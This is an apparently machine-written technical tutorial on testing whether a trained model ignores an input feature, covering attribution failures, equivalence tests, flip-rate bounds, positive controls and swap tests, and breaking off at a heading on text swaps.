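# Interventional tests of whether a trained model ignores an input feature

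## What it means for a model to ignore a feature

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples, and ordinary training does not limit which parts of the input the rule may use. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known case in which researchers found that systems trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays relied on hospital tags in the images, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. These systems generalized poorly.

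Developers and auditors often want to establish that a trained model ignores some feature, meaning a part or property of the input, such as the tag on an X-ray, the name on a job application, or the background of a photograph. A model ignores a feature over a stated set of inputs and interventions if its output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. An interventional test checks this by changing the feature, or the data that carry it, and recording any change in the output.

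The common alternative is attribution, which scores each input feature for its share in one prediction. Auditors take a score near zero as a sign that the model does not use the feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) first interprets scores this way and later gives counterexamples. A feature can score near zero even when changing it changes the model's answer.

### Training against an attribution score

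The inference from a low score to non-use matters most where developers have trained the model to produce low scores. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the method. Their attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in one input entry. An annotator marks the entries that should not matter, setting $A_{nd}=1$ for entry $d$ of example $n$, and training then minimizes

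$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss over the classes $k$. The second penalizes any nonzero gradient with respect to a marked entry, and the third keeps the parameters $\theta$ small.

Ross and colleagues tested this penalty on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% on digits without squares. The researchers report that the penalty overcame this problem.

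Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote the idea in general form as the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is the table of attributions from any method and $\Omega$ is any differentiable penalty on it. Developers still use such penalties. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply them to concepts inside large vision and language models. They define reliance as whether the model's answer would change if the concept changed, and caution that a lower training penalty does not establish that the unwanted behavior or the concept is gone.

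### How a low score can coexist with use

Suppose a model's output depends only on a tag $t$, through $f(t)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(20(t-0.5))$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and real tags are always 0 or 1. The output is about 0.00005 at $t=0$ and about 0.99995 at $t=1$. The slope, $20f(1-f)$, is about 0.0009 at both values, so a penalty on this gradient would be almost zero. Yet a swap, which replaces one real value of the tag with the other and keeps everything else fixed, moves the output from about 0.00005 to about 0.99995. The function is nearly flat at both real values, which is usually called saturation, and is steep only around $t=0.5$, where the slope reaches 5 but no real tag lies.

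The formula above does catch this particular case, because Ross and colleagues penalize the slope of the log probabilities, summed over classes. Here that sum is $20(1-2f)$, which is close to 20 in size at both real values. But the log version fails too if the model passes $20f(t)-10$ through a second sigmoid. The output still jumps from 0.00005 to 0.99995, while the summed log-probability slope falls to about 0.018 at both real values, and a steeper step would make it arbitrarily small. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) makes the general point that the log form is more stable than the plain gradient but still saturates, so the penalty may miss features that the model uses.

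Besides saturation, a gradient penalty can fail because it acts only at the training points. Heo and colleagues fitted a small network to two-dimensional data in which the vertical coordinate was supposed to be irrelevant. The decision boundary ran almost vertically past every training point, so the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate was near zero there. Between the points the boundary curved, so the classification still varied with the vertical coordinate. Strong smoothing of the whole model straightened the boundary. They also proved a theorem about functions inferred from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth functions). Even with the derivative fixed at zero at every training point, the output still shifts when the irrelevant coordinate moves, by at least an amount that shrinks only as the functions become smoother overall.

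Heo and colleagues also built a harder digit task in which half of each image was a decoy that revealed the label in training but indicated a random wrong label in the test. They compared the gradient penalty with interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on the output over a range of decoy values and trains against the worst of them. The median gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 for the gradient-penalized model and 6.7 for the interval-bound model, a ratio of nearly 3,000. Test accuracy was 72.5% for the gradient-penalized model and 68.1% for the interval-bound model, and accuracy on the worst digit class was 46.2% and 47.6%. If the decoy gradient measured dependence on the decoy, we would expect the accuracies to differ far more. However, the comparison is confounded because the gradient penalty also damped the response to the real digit, which would lower accuracy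 even if the model ignored the decoy. Training with both methods together gave an accuracy of 96.9%.

Integrated gradients is the standard repair for saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it as a sum of gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for "feature absent", to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

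For the single-sigmoid model with baseline 0, the path to a tag of 1 crosses the steep region, so the tag correctly receives an attribution of 0.9999. If the tag is 0, the factor $x_i-x_i'$ is zero, so the tag receives exactly zero, however much changing it would affect the output. In an example from the 2020 article on baselines, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, but a patient's reading of 0 gets no importance against an all-zeros baseline. With a black baseline image, black pixels also get no importance, even when they make up the object.

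Erion and colleagues address this with expected gradients, which averages the formula over many baselines drawn from the data. In the example above, a tag of 0 now receives a score of about −0.5 if the tag is 1 in half the baselines. But a tag that affects the output can still score zero. Suppose a tag $t$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the output is $(1+t)/2$. For an input with $t=0$, the contributions from the baselines at −1 and 1 cancel, so the tag scores zero, even though changing it to either value changes the output by 0.5.

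Such cases keep turning up because the relevant axiom for attribution methods is a one-way implication. As stated in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), if a feature has no impact on the model's output, its attribution is zero for any input. An auditor who infers from a zero score that a feature has no impact needs the converse, which the axiom does not imply.

### Four meanings of "ignores"

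People use "ignore" for at least four claims of different strength, so we have to define the word before testing whether a model ignores a feature. We write an input as $(r,t)$, where $t$ is the feature and $r$ is everything else.

1. Constant everywhere: $f(r,t)=f(r,t')$ for every possible $r$ and every pair of values $t,t'$.
2. Constant on realistic inputs: the same equality, but only for those $r$ that can occur where the model is in use.
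3. Stable for each individual: for every actual case, the prediction stays the same under any change of the feature that could realistically have happened to that case.
4. Zero on average: the changes in output that come from changing the feature cancel out over the population.

Each claim implies the one below it, provided the change touches the feature alone, and none implies the one above.

A model might use the hospital tag only when the age field holds a negative number. Because no patient has a negative age, changing the tag never changes the model's output on realistic inputs, but it can on others. Whether this matters depends on whether inputs with negative ages can reach the model, by accident or by design.

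Suppose two hospitals are in different cities. Scanners at one print tag A1 or A2, and scanners at the other print B1 or B2. A patient could easily have been scanned on the other machine in the same hospital, but not on one in the other city. A model that treats A1 and A2 alike and B1 and B2 alike, but treats the A tags differently from the B tags, is stable for each individual patient. It still gives different answers to two realistic images that differ only in the tag.

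That the average effect is zero is by far the weakest claim, because effects on individual patients can cancel out. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the tag matches the patient's sex and 0 otherwise, with both coded 0 or 1 and half the patients having each code. Changing the tag from 0 to 1 raises the output for one half and lowers it for the other, so the average effect is zero even though swapping the tag reverses every prediction.

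The proviso about changing the feature alone matters because some other parts of an input, its copies, carry the same information. Had the patient gone to another hospital, the tag would have been different, and perhaps the border of the image too. A realistic change may therefore alter the copies as well, and a model whose output stays constant when only the tag changes can then give the same patient a different prediction. The literature calls the individual-level property counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction for each input would be the same had the feature been different.

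Fel and colleagues' definition of reliance is closest to this third meaning, while the attribution axiom about features with no impact concerns the first. An auditor who says a model is "not using" the tag could mean any of the four, and a test for one may not settle the others. In practice, people also count a feature as ignored if its effect is small enough to fall within a margin fixed in advance.

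### A toy world with four models

Models whose use of the feature is known exactly make useful examples. Suppose every variable is a bit, and the label $y$ takes each value with equal probability. A core signal $c$, which the model ought to use, matches $y$ 90% of the time. A tag $t$ also matches $y$ 90% of the time, independently of $c$ given $y$. A border $b$ and a font $g$ are exact copies of $t$. A context bit $k$ equals 1 on 2% of inputs, independently of all the other variables; it could represent a rare type of scanner.

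Model I outputs $c$ and ignores the tag. Model T outputs $t$. Model R outputs $t$ when $k=1$ and $c$ otherwise, so it uses the tag only in the rare context. Model M outputs the majority value of $t$, $b$ and $g$.

All four models are right 90% of the time, so accuracy on ordinary data cannot distinguish them. No model could be more accurate than this. The signals $c$ and $t$ agree on 82% of inputs, and they are both right on 81% of all inputs. On the remaining 18% they disagree and each is equally likely to be right, so a model can get only half of these inputs right, which adds 9%. Models T and M give identical outputs on all natural data. Models I and R differ on only 0.36% of it, the inputs where $k=1$ and the two signals disagree.

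Attribution does poorly here. To apply integrated gradients, we extend each rule to fractional values in the obvious way (model R, for example, becomes $kt+(1-k)c$) and use all zeros as the baseline. In the last three columns of the table, only $t$ changes and the copies stay the same.

| Model | Output | Integrated gradient of the tag | Constant everywhere | Constant on realistic inputs | Average effect of moving $t$ from 0 to 1 |
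|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $c$ | 0 | yes | yes | 0 |
| T | $t$ | 1 if $t=1$, otherwise 0 | no | no | 1 |
| R | $t$ if $k=1$, otherwise $c$ | 1/2 if $k=1$ and $t=1$, otherwise 0 | no | no | 0.02 |
| M | majority of $t,b,g$ | 1/3 if $t=1$, otherwise 0 | no | yes | 0 |

Model T depends only on the tag, yet the tag scores zero on half of all inputs. In model R, the tag's average score is about 1% of the core signal's, which an auditor could easily dismiss, although the tag determines every answer in the rare context. Model M shows the opposite error: the tag scores 1/3 whenever it equals 1, but changing it on a realistic input does not change the output, because the border and the font together override it.

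Model M is also the case where the choice of meaning matters most. Its prediction is constant in $t$ on realistic inputs, but not on all inputs, because the tag determines the prediction when the border and font disagree. If a change of hospital changes the border and font along with the tag, model M reverses its prediction for every individual.

### Impossibility results for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no attribution method that is both complete and linear can avoid these problems. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output there and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP,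 a popular method that assigns credit by averaging over subsets of features.

The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary over an interval around the example, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighborhood that the auditor cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain simple piecewise-linear functions with any chosen behavior inside that neighborhood, and neural networks of moderate size meet this. Now take any test that looks only at the scores and decides whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Let its sensitivity be the worst-case probability that it flags a model that does depend on the feature, and its specificity the worst-case probability that it clears one that does not. Then

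$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin achieves without looking at the model.

The proof's construction is easy to follow in one dimension, where completeness alone implies that the score equals $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the function far from $x$ while keeping it the same near $x$ can give that average any value. So for any local behavior and any score, there is a model with both. For example, a function that is flat near $x$ and one that is steep there can both receive a score of zero.

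This is a worst-case result over all models in a class, so attribution methods might work better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The experiments changed a feature by up to 10% of its range and counted it as used if the change moved the output further than 80% of the changes in a reference set did. This is a much smaller intervention than swapping a tag outright. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover two-valued tags, because it requires a continuous feature or, according to a remark in the paper, a discrete one with more than a few values. However,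 the table above shows that integrated gradients also fails on two-valued tags.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a machine-checked version of the proof, that no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete when the features are collinear (strongly correlated), as copies are. "Complete" here means, roughly, that the ranking orders every pair. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models exist that rank the correlated features differently. The toy world has this property, since a model that outputs the border $b$ matches model T on every natural input. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

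An auditor also cannot rely on a second method to confirm the first, because methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the integration path. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

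Bilodeau and colleagues draw a practical conclusion: state concretely what you want to know about the model's behavior, then evaluate the model itself, many times if need be. For a single feature they give a test that never flags a model whose output is truly constant. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to catch any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random evaluations detect it with probability at least

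$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L=1$, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, five evaluations give 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 evaluations for a little over 90%. A two-valued tag needs far fewer, since one extra evaluation shows exactly what the tag does on a given input. That result doesn't carry over to other inputs, and model R would pass the check on 98% of them.

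## Stating the claim and deciding what result would support it

Before they see any results, auditors have to turn "the model ignores the tag" into a claim that a sample can support or refute. Otherwise, they can't say anything about the inputs they didn't check. The claim has five parts: the feature and its copies, the intervention, the population of inputs, the output, and the margin.

The choice of which copies of the feature to change can alone determine the result, as it does for model M. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in discrimination testing, where a tester invents a person who matches a real applicant in everything except a protected attribute and compares the two decisions. A difference can serve as legal proof of discrimination. However, the test detects nothing if other variables capture the attribute, and a developer can exploit this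 to pass. So the claim should list which copies change with the feature and which stay fixed.

The intervention is the exact change to the input, such as replacing the real hospital tag with another hospital's. Covering the tag with a blank patch would be a different intervention and could give a different result. The population is the set of inputs the auditor draws test cases from, such as all chest X-rays that two hospitals took in 2025.

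The output can be a class, a probability or a score. Suppose a swap moves the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.55 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the class stays the same, but the change matters if the clinic ranks patients by probability or later raises the threshold to 0.9. A swap that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the class, although the probability rises by only 0.02.

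The scale used to measure the change also matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests language models that answer surveys in place of people, changing one field of a respondent's profile (gender, role or education) at a time. It divides the average change in the answers by the spread of the changes across respondents, and separately by the spread of real people's answers. If every answer shifts by nearly the same tiny amount, the first measure is very large because it divides by a spread close to zero. Setting the margin in the units in which people will use the output avoids this problem.

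### Choosing the margin

No sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the auditor needs a margin, the largest effect at which the model still counts as ignoring the feature. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what smallest result would change what practitioners do. In some fields, regulators have already set the margin. For example, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

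For decisions about people, it helps to convert the margin into a number of cases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, equates a 3-point effect with about 30 decisions in every 1,000 applications. Strictly, 30 is a minimum, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a swap makes 50 applicants succeed and 20 fail, the acceptance rate rises by 3 points but 70 decisions have changed.

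*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that psychologists use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test as the margin if they have no practical reason to prefer a particular one. With 100 participants in each of two groups, this margin is about 0.41 standard deviations. This seems a poor rule for audits, because an auditor who tests fewer cases gets a looser margin.

A complete claim might be: "On chest X-rays that hospitals A and B took in 2025, replacing the printed tag with the other hospital's tag, without changing the border or font, changes the predicted class in fewer than 1% of images."

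### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose an auditor swaps the tag on 20 X-rays. The predicted probability rises by 0.004 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.06. A t-test of whether the average change differs from zero gives p = 0.77, so the auditor reports that the tag had no effect.

It is a mistake to treat a non-significant result as evidence that the model ignores the feature. As Tomek and colleagues explain, such a result can arise because there is no meaningful effect, or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. If non-significance counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass a model would be to test it on very few inputs. The mistake is common. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant test.

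Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that in large administrative datasets a significance test will detect any nonzero gap, so the test flags models whose disparity is well within the regulator's tolerance.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin. The model passes only if the data contradict this assumption. The usual version is two one-sided tests (TOST).

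1. Fix the margin $\Delta$ before looking at the data.
2. For each of $n$ inputs, compute the change $d_i=f(r_i,t_i')-f(r_i,t_i)$, where $t_i'$ is the new value of the feature.
3. Compute the mean change $\bar d$, the standard deviation $s$ of the changes, and the standard error $s/\sqrt n$.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true mean is $-\Delta$ or lower, and the hypothesis that it is $\Delta$ or higher, using

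$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+\Delta}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-\Delta}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

5. Conclude that the mean change is within the margin only if $t_L$ is above the critical value and $t_U$ is below minus the critical value. At the 5% level the critical value is about 1.65 for large samples.

The last step is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests excludes 5% in one tail.

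With a margin of 0.02, the model fails the test on the 20 X-rays above. The standard error is 0.0134, so $t_U=-1.19$, but passing with a sample this small requires a value below −1.73. The 90% interval runs from −0.019 to 0.027, so the data are compatible with an effect above the margin. If the auditor had tested 200 X-rays and found the same mean and standard deviation, the model would pass. The standard error would fall to 0.0042, $t_L$ would be 5.7 and $t_U$ would be −3.8, and the interval would run from −0.003 to 0.011. The ordinary p-value would drop from 0.77 to 0.35, so an auditor who read a high p-value as support for "no effect" would prefer the smaller study.

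Running both kinds of test can also show that an effect is real but negligible, when the mean differs significantly from zero but still lies within the margin. If the mean neither differs significantly from zero nor passes the equivalence test, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs more data.

Researchers can calculate the sample size in advance. By Lakens's approximation for paired data, a test at the 5% level needs about $8.56\,(s/\Delta)^2$ pairs to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming the true mean change is zero. For $s=0.06$ and $\Delta=0.02$, that is 78 pairs. Halving the margin to 0.01 raises the number to 309.

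*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in language models' decisions, shows how extra data can help rule out an effect larger than a chosen margin. The researchers tested whether the bias depended on the format of the answer, rating or ranking. The estimate was 0.01, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include the reversal that earlier work had reported. They then added 12,000 hiring slots and estimated the difference between groups in ranking alone. It was 0.008 positions, with an upper bound of 0.052, inside the margin of 0.067 that they had declared beforehand. They commissioned this extension after seeing the first estimate and kept it out of their preregistered analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a planned test.

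### Signed and absolute changes

Passing the test above supports only the weakest meaning of "ignores", that the changes average out to roughly zero. Suppose model T outputs the tag itself. If half the inputs have $t=0$ and half have $t=1$, swapping the tag raises the output by 1 on one half and lowers it by 1 on the other, so the mean signed change is 0 although the mean absolute change is 1. With 10,000 such pairs, the 90% interval for the signed mean is about ±0.016, so T passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 even though it uses only the tag.

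*Plausible but Not Valid* partly solves this problem by signing each difference according to the direction of its swap, for example so that a positive value always means a move toward women's answers. The signed changes then average 1 for model T, as they should, but they still cancel out for the earlier model that checks whether the tag matches the patient's sex. The mean absolute change is 1 for both models.

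An absolute change can't be negative, so only the upper margin needs testing. But if a language model samples its answers at random, two runs on the same input can differ, and this noise will raise the mean absolute change above zero even when the model ignores the feature. The tester can measure the noise by running unchanged inputs twice.

*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline for language models, in which the effect of changing a feature such as a patient's gender is compared with the effect of harmless rewording. It repeated an earlier experiment on racial bias with this baseline and found that four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant baseline effect. This comparison tests whether the model responds more to the feature than to harmless rewording. It can't show that the output stays constant when the feature changes, because a model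 could react equally to both kinds of edit.

### How many pairs

When the output is a class, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. A t-test is unsafe here because if none of 100 pairs flips, the standard deviation is zero and the formula appears to rule out any effect.

The exact calculation is simple. If the true flip rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ pairs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction:

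$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The table applies it to swaps and also gives the chance of seeing no flips from model R, which uses the tag on 2% of inputs.

| Pairs, none of which flips | 95% upper bound on the flip rate | Chance that model R shows no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | 56% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

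A test of 100 pairs therefore has about a one in eight chance of missing model R, and the auditor needs 149 pairs to bring that chance below 5%. To claim a flip rate below 1%, the auditor needs at least 299 pairs without a flip.

Requiring zero flips can fail a model whose true flip rate is well within the margin. A model with a true flip rate of 0.5% gets through 299 pairs without a flip only 22% of the time. An auditor can allow an occasional flip by planning a larger test, since one flip in 473 pairs also bounds the rate below 1%. The auditor has to fix the number of pairs and the number of permitted flips in advance. Otherwise, they can keep adding pairs until the model passes.

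Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the same numbers as evidence for one hypothesis over another. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the chances of a failure per trial under the worse and the better hypothesis. Suppose an auditor thinks models R and I equally likely. After 100 clean pairs the factor is 0.13, which leaves a 12% probability that the model is R. Distinguishing two nonzero rates takes more work: to shift the odds tenfold between rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates 458 clean trials. Kaur also shows that it is more efficient to choose trials on which the hypotheses disagree strongly than to add trials. If the auditor knew to test inputs with $k=1$, a single pair would tell R from I.

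### What the bound covers

The formula assumes independent pairs. If 300 X-rays come from 30 patients, and a patient's images tend to flip or not flip together, the auditor has closer to 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 9.5% instead of 1%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none in 20 components, for an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting the same results in finer units gave none in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. Under the protocol, the second count is only descriptive, and the conclusion is based on the 20 components.

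The bound also holds only for the population from which the auditor drew the pairs. If a hospital bought more of the rare scanners and $k=1$ rose from 2% of inputs to 30%, model R's flip rate would rise to 30% without any change in the model. A bound for the whole population also doesn't apply to each part of it. Among 300 random inputs, about six have $k=1$. If none of the six flipped, the upper bound on the flip rate for inputs with $k=1$ would still be 39%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that one can apply the $3/n$ rule separately to age and gender groups, using each group's own $n$.

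Testing more pairs doesn't help if the intervention changes the tag but not its copies. Swapping only the tag on natural inputs gives model M a true flip rate of exactly zero, so M passes the test at any sample size.

### Positive controls

If no predictions change, the test may be broken. For example, if a bug in the test script gives the model the original image instead of the edited one, even a model that uses the feature will pass. To rule this out, the tester runs the same image pairs through a positive control, a model known to use the feature, and trusts a pass only if the control fails.

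For a test of predicted classes, a tester can build a control by wrapping the audited model in a rule that sets the answer from the tag on a chosen share of inputs. With a share of 2%, the control behaves like model R, and a working test of 300 pairs should detect its use of the tag 99.8% of the time. A control that always follows the tag, like model T, would reveal a broken script but not a sample that is too small.

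Training a control takes more care, because a model doesn't necessarily use a feature that predicts the label, as model I shows. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. Its creators had made the background perfectly predictive and assumed that an accurate model must rely on it. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained on that data was accurate on the foreground alone, the background alone and both together.

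They solve this by changing the labels as well. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and reverse it otherwise, so a model that uses only the original content can be right at most $\max(r,1-r)$ of the time. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, that depends on the new label. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds that limit must be using the mark.

The same reasoning gives a minimum flip rate. Suppose $r\ge 0.5$, the mark always agrees with the new label, and adding or removing it changes the prediction on a share $\varphi$ of inputs. On the other inputs the model is right at most $r$ of the time, so its accuracy $p$ is at most $\varphi+(1-\varphi)r$, and therefore

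$$\varphi\ge\frac{p-r}{1-r}.$$

With fully random labels ($r=0.5$) and 95% accuracy, at least 90% of predictions must flip. The mark has to be confined to the feature under test. If the border and font also followed the new label, high accuracy would show only that the model uses at least one of the three.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers this way on pairs of similar bird species, using blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark as the mark. Seventy of them exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested consistently attributed these models' predictions to the altered region. The best, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. In a text experiment, the only clue to a beer review's label was the choice between "a" and "the". The model was over 97% accurate, but these words received 8.6% of its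 attention weight, which people often read as attribution, and made up 7.9% of the text. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any planned method on models like these before analyzing the real one.

A tester can also assemble controls from existing parts. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 vision models this way, covering 18 types of reliance, in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird or a woman wearing an apron. The model returns the detector's full score for the object if the attribute is present, and otherwise multiplies the score by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By this rule, a higher $\alpha$ should mean weaker reliance, but Li and colleagues treat 0.9 as the strong setting and 0.5 as the weak one.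 A tester who needs controls of known strength should therefore measure the change in score directly. The dependence is also only as exact as the second network's detection of the attribute.

Li and colleagues used the models to evaluate an agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that investigates what a model relies on by generating and editing images. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' responses better when the reliance was strong. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. When a model needed both attributes for a full score, the agent identified both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in only one of five cases and neither in three. Removing one attribute from an image doesn't change such a model's response while the other is present, much as the border and font hide the tag's effect in model M. A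 test that detects reliance in a control model with a single attribute may therefore still miss this kind of dependence.

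## Swapping the feature's value and measuring the change

A swap test runs the same trained model on each case before and after changing the feature's value. If nothing else in the input changes, any change in output beyond random sampling noise must come from the feature. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose which values to compare, such as hospital A's tag and hospital B's tag.
2. Edit each test input so that the feature takes the new value.
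3. Check that the feature changed and that nothing else did.
4. Run the unchanged model on both versions.
5. For each input, compute the change in output and note whether the predicted class flipped. Then average the changes, with and without their signs, and compare the result with the margin.

Editing and checking take almost no effort when the feature is a column in a table. For text and images, they are most of the work, and a mistake in either can create a spurious effect or hide a real one.

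### Exact swaps in a table field

When the feature has its own column, a script can overwrite its value and leave every other column alone. The auditor can also try all $V$ possible values, which takes $V-1$ extra runs per record and shows every output the model can give for that record when only this field changes. For 2,000 patients and ten hospitals, that makes 18,000 extra runs, which a small tabular model usually finishes in seconds or minutes.

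Trying every value is worthwhile because a model can treat just one of them differently. Suppose a model lowers the risk score for patients from hospital J and treats the other nine hospitals alike. Swapping A for B never changes its output. If the auditor gives each patient from the other nine hospitals one randomly chosen new hospital, only about one in nine of those swaps will be to J. Running all ten values shows the effect on every record. The range, the largest output minus the smallest, is a convenient summary for each record.

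The toy world has only five input bits, so we can check every case. Eight kinds of record occur naturally, one for each combination of $c$, $t$ and $k$, because the border and font always match the tag. If the border and font can take any value, the four bits other than the tag have 16 settings.

| Model | Natural records whose output changes when only $t$ is swapped | Flip rate on natural data | Settings of the other four bits in which $t$ matters |
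|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0 of 16 |
| T | 8 of 8 | 100% | 16 of 16 |
| R | 4 of 8 | 2% | 8 of 16 |
| M | 0 of 8 | 0% | 8 of 16 |

A random sample of natural records can miss model R's use of the feature if it leaves out the rare context where R uses it. An exhaustive check always includes that context, so it detects the use. Model M passes only on the natural records.

Exhaustive checks of this kind become impossible as the number of fields grows. Thirty other two-valued fields have more than a billion combinations, and a field such as income has too many values to list. The auditor can still try every hospital on each sampled record, but this doesn't show whether the model ignores the hospital on records outside the sample.

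### Proving that a model ignores a field

For some models, it is possible to prove that a field is ignored on every record. A linear model ignores a field if the field's coefficient is zero. A set of decision trees ignores it if no tree splits on it. A neural network ignores it if all the first-layer weights on the field are zero. The condition on the network is sufficient but not necessary, because the effects of nonzero weights can cancel out in later layers.

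A more general method for networks uses two copies of the same network. Both copies receive the same values for all other fields, $r$, but different values of the feature, $t$ and $t'$. A solver then searches for a case in which the outputs differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$r\in D,\qquad t,t'\in T,\qquad |f(r,t)-f(r,t')|>\varepsilon .$$

Here $D$ is the set of records that the claim covers and $T$ is the set of values the feature can take. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the model ignores the feature over all of $D$, up to the tolerance. Otherwise the solver returns a case in which the feature matters.

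Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the choice of $D$. Suppose the earlier model, which used the tag only at negative ages, outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1-a)$, where $a$ is the patient's age, the tag $t$ is 0 or 1, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For any age from 0 to 120, $t-1-a$ is zero or less, so the output is zero for both tags and the proof succeeds. If $D$ also includes an age of −5, perhaps entered by mistake, the proof fails because the output is 4 with $t=0$ and 5 with $t=1$.

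The main limitation of exact proofs is network size. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so two copies of a network with 300 units have up to $2^{600}$ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Exact proofs are therefore realistic for small networks like those trained on tabular data, but not for large image or language models.

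Interval bound propagation, which Heo and colleagues used in training, scales much better because it only computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit in turn, but these limits can be too loose. For example, suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+t)$ in two separate units and subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but if $a$ and $t$ are both between 0 and 1, the method bounds each unit between 0 and 2, and therefore the output between −2 and 2. Failing to prove that a model ignores a feature this way is therefore not evidence that the model uses it.

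A proof also requires a formula for the swap. Writing one is easy for a column of a table and possible for a fixed block of pixels, but nobody has a formula for "the same review in a more positive tone".

### Swapping features in text

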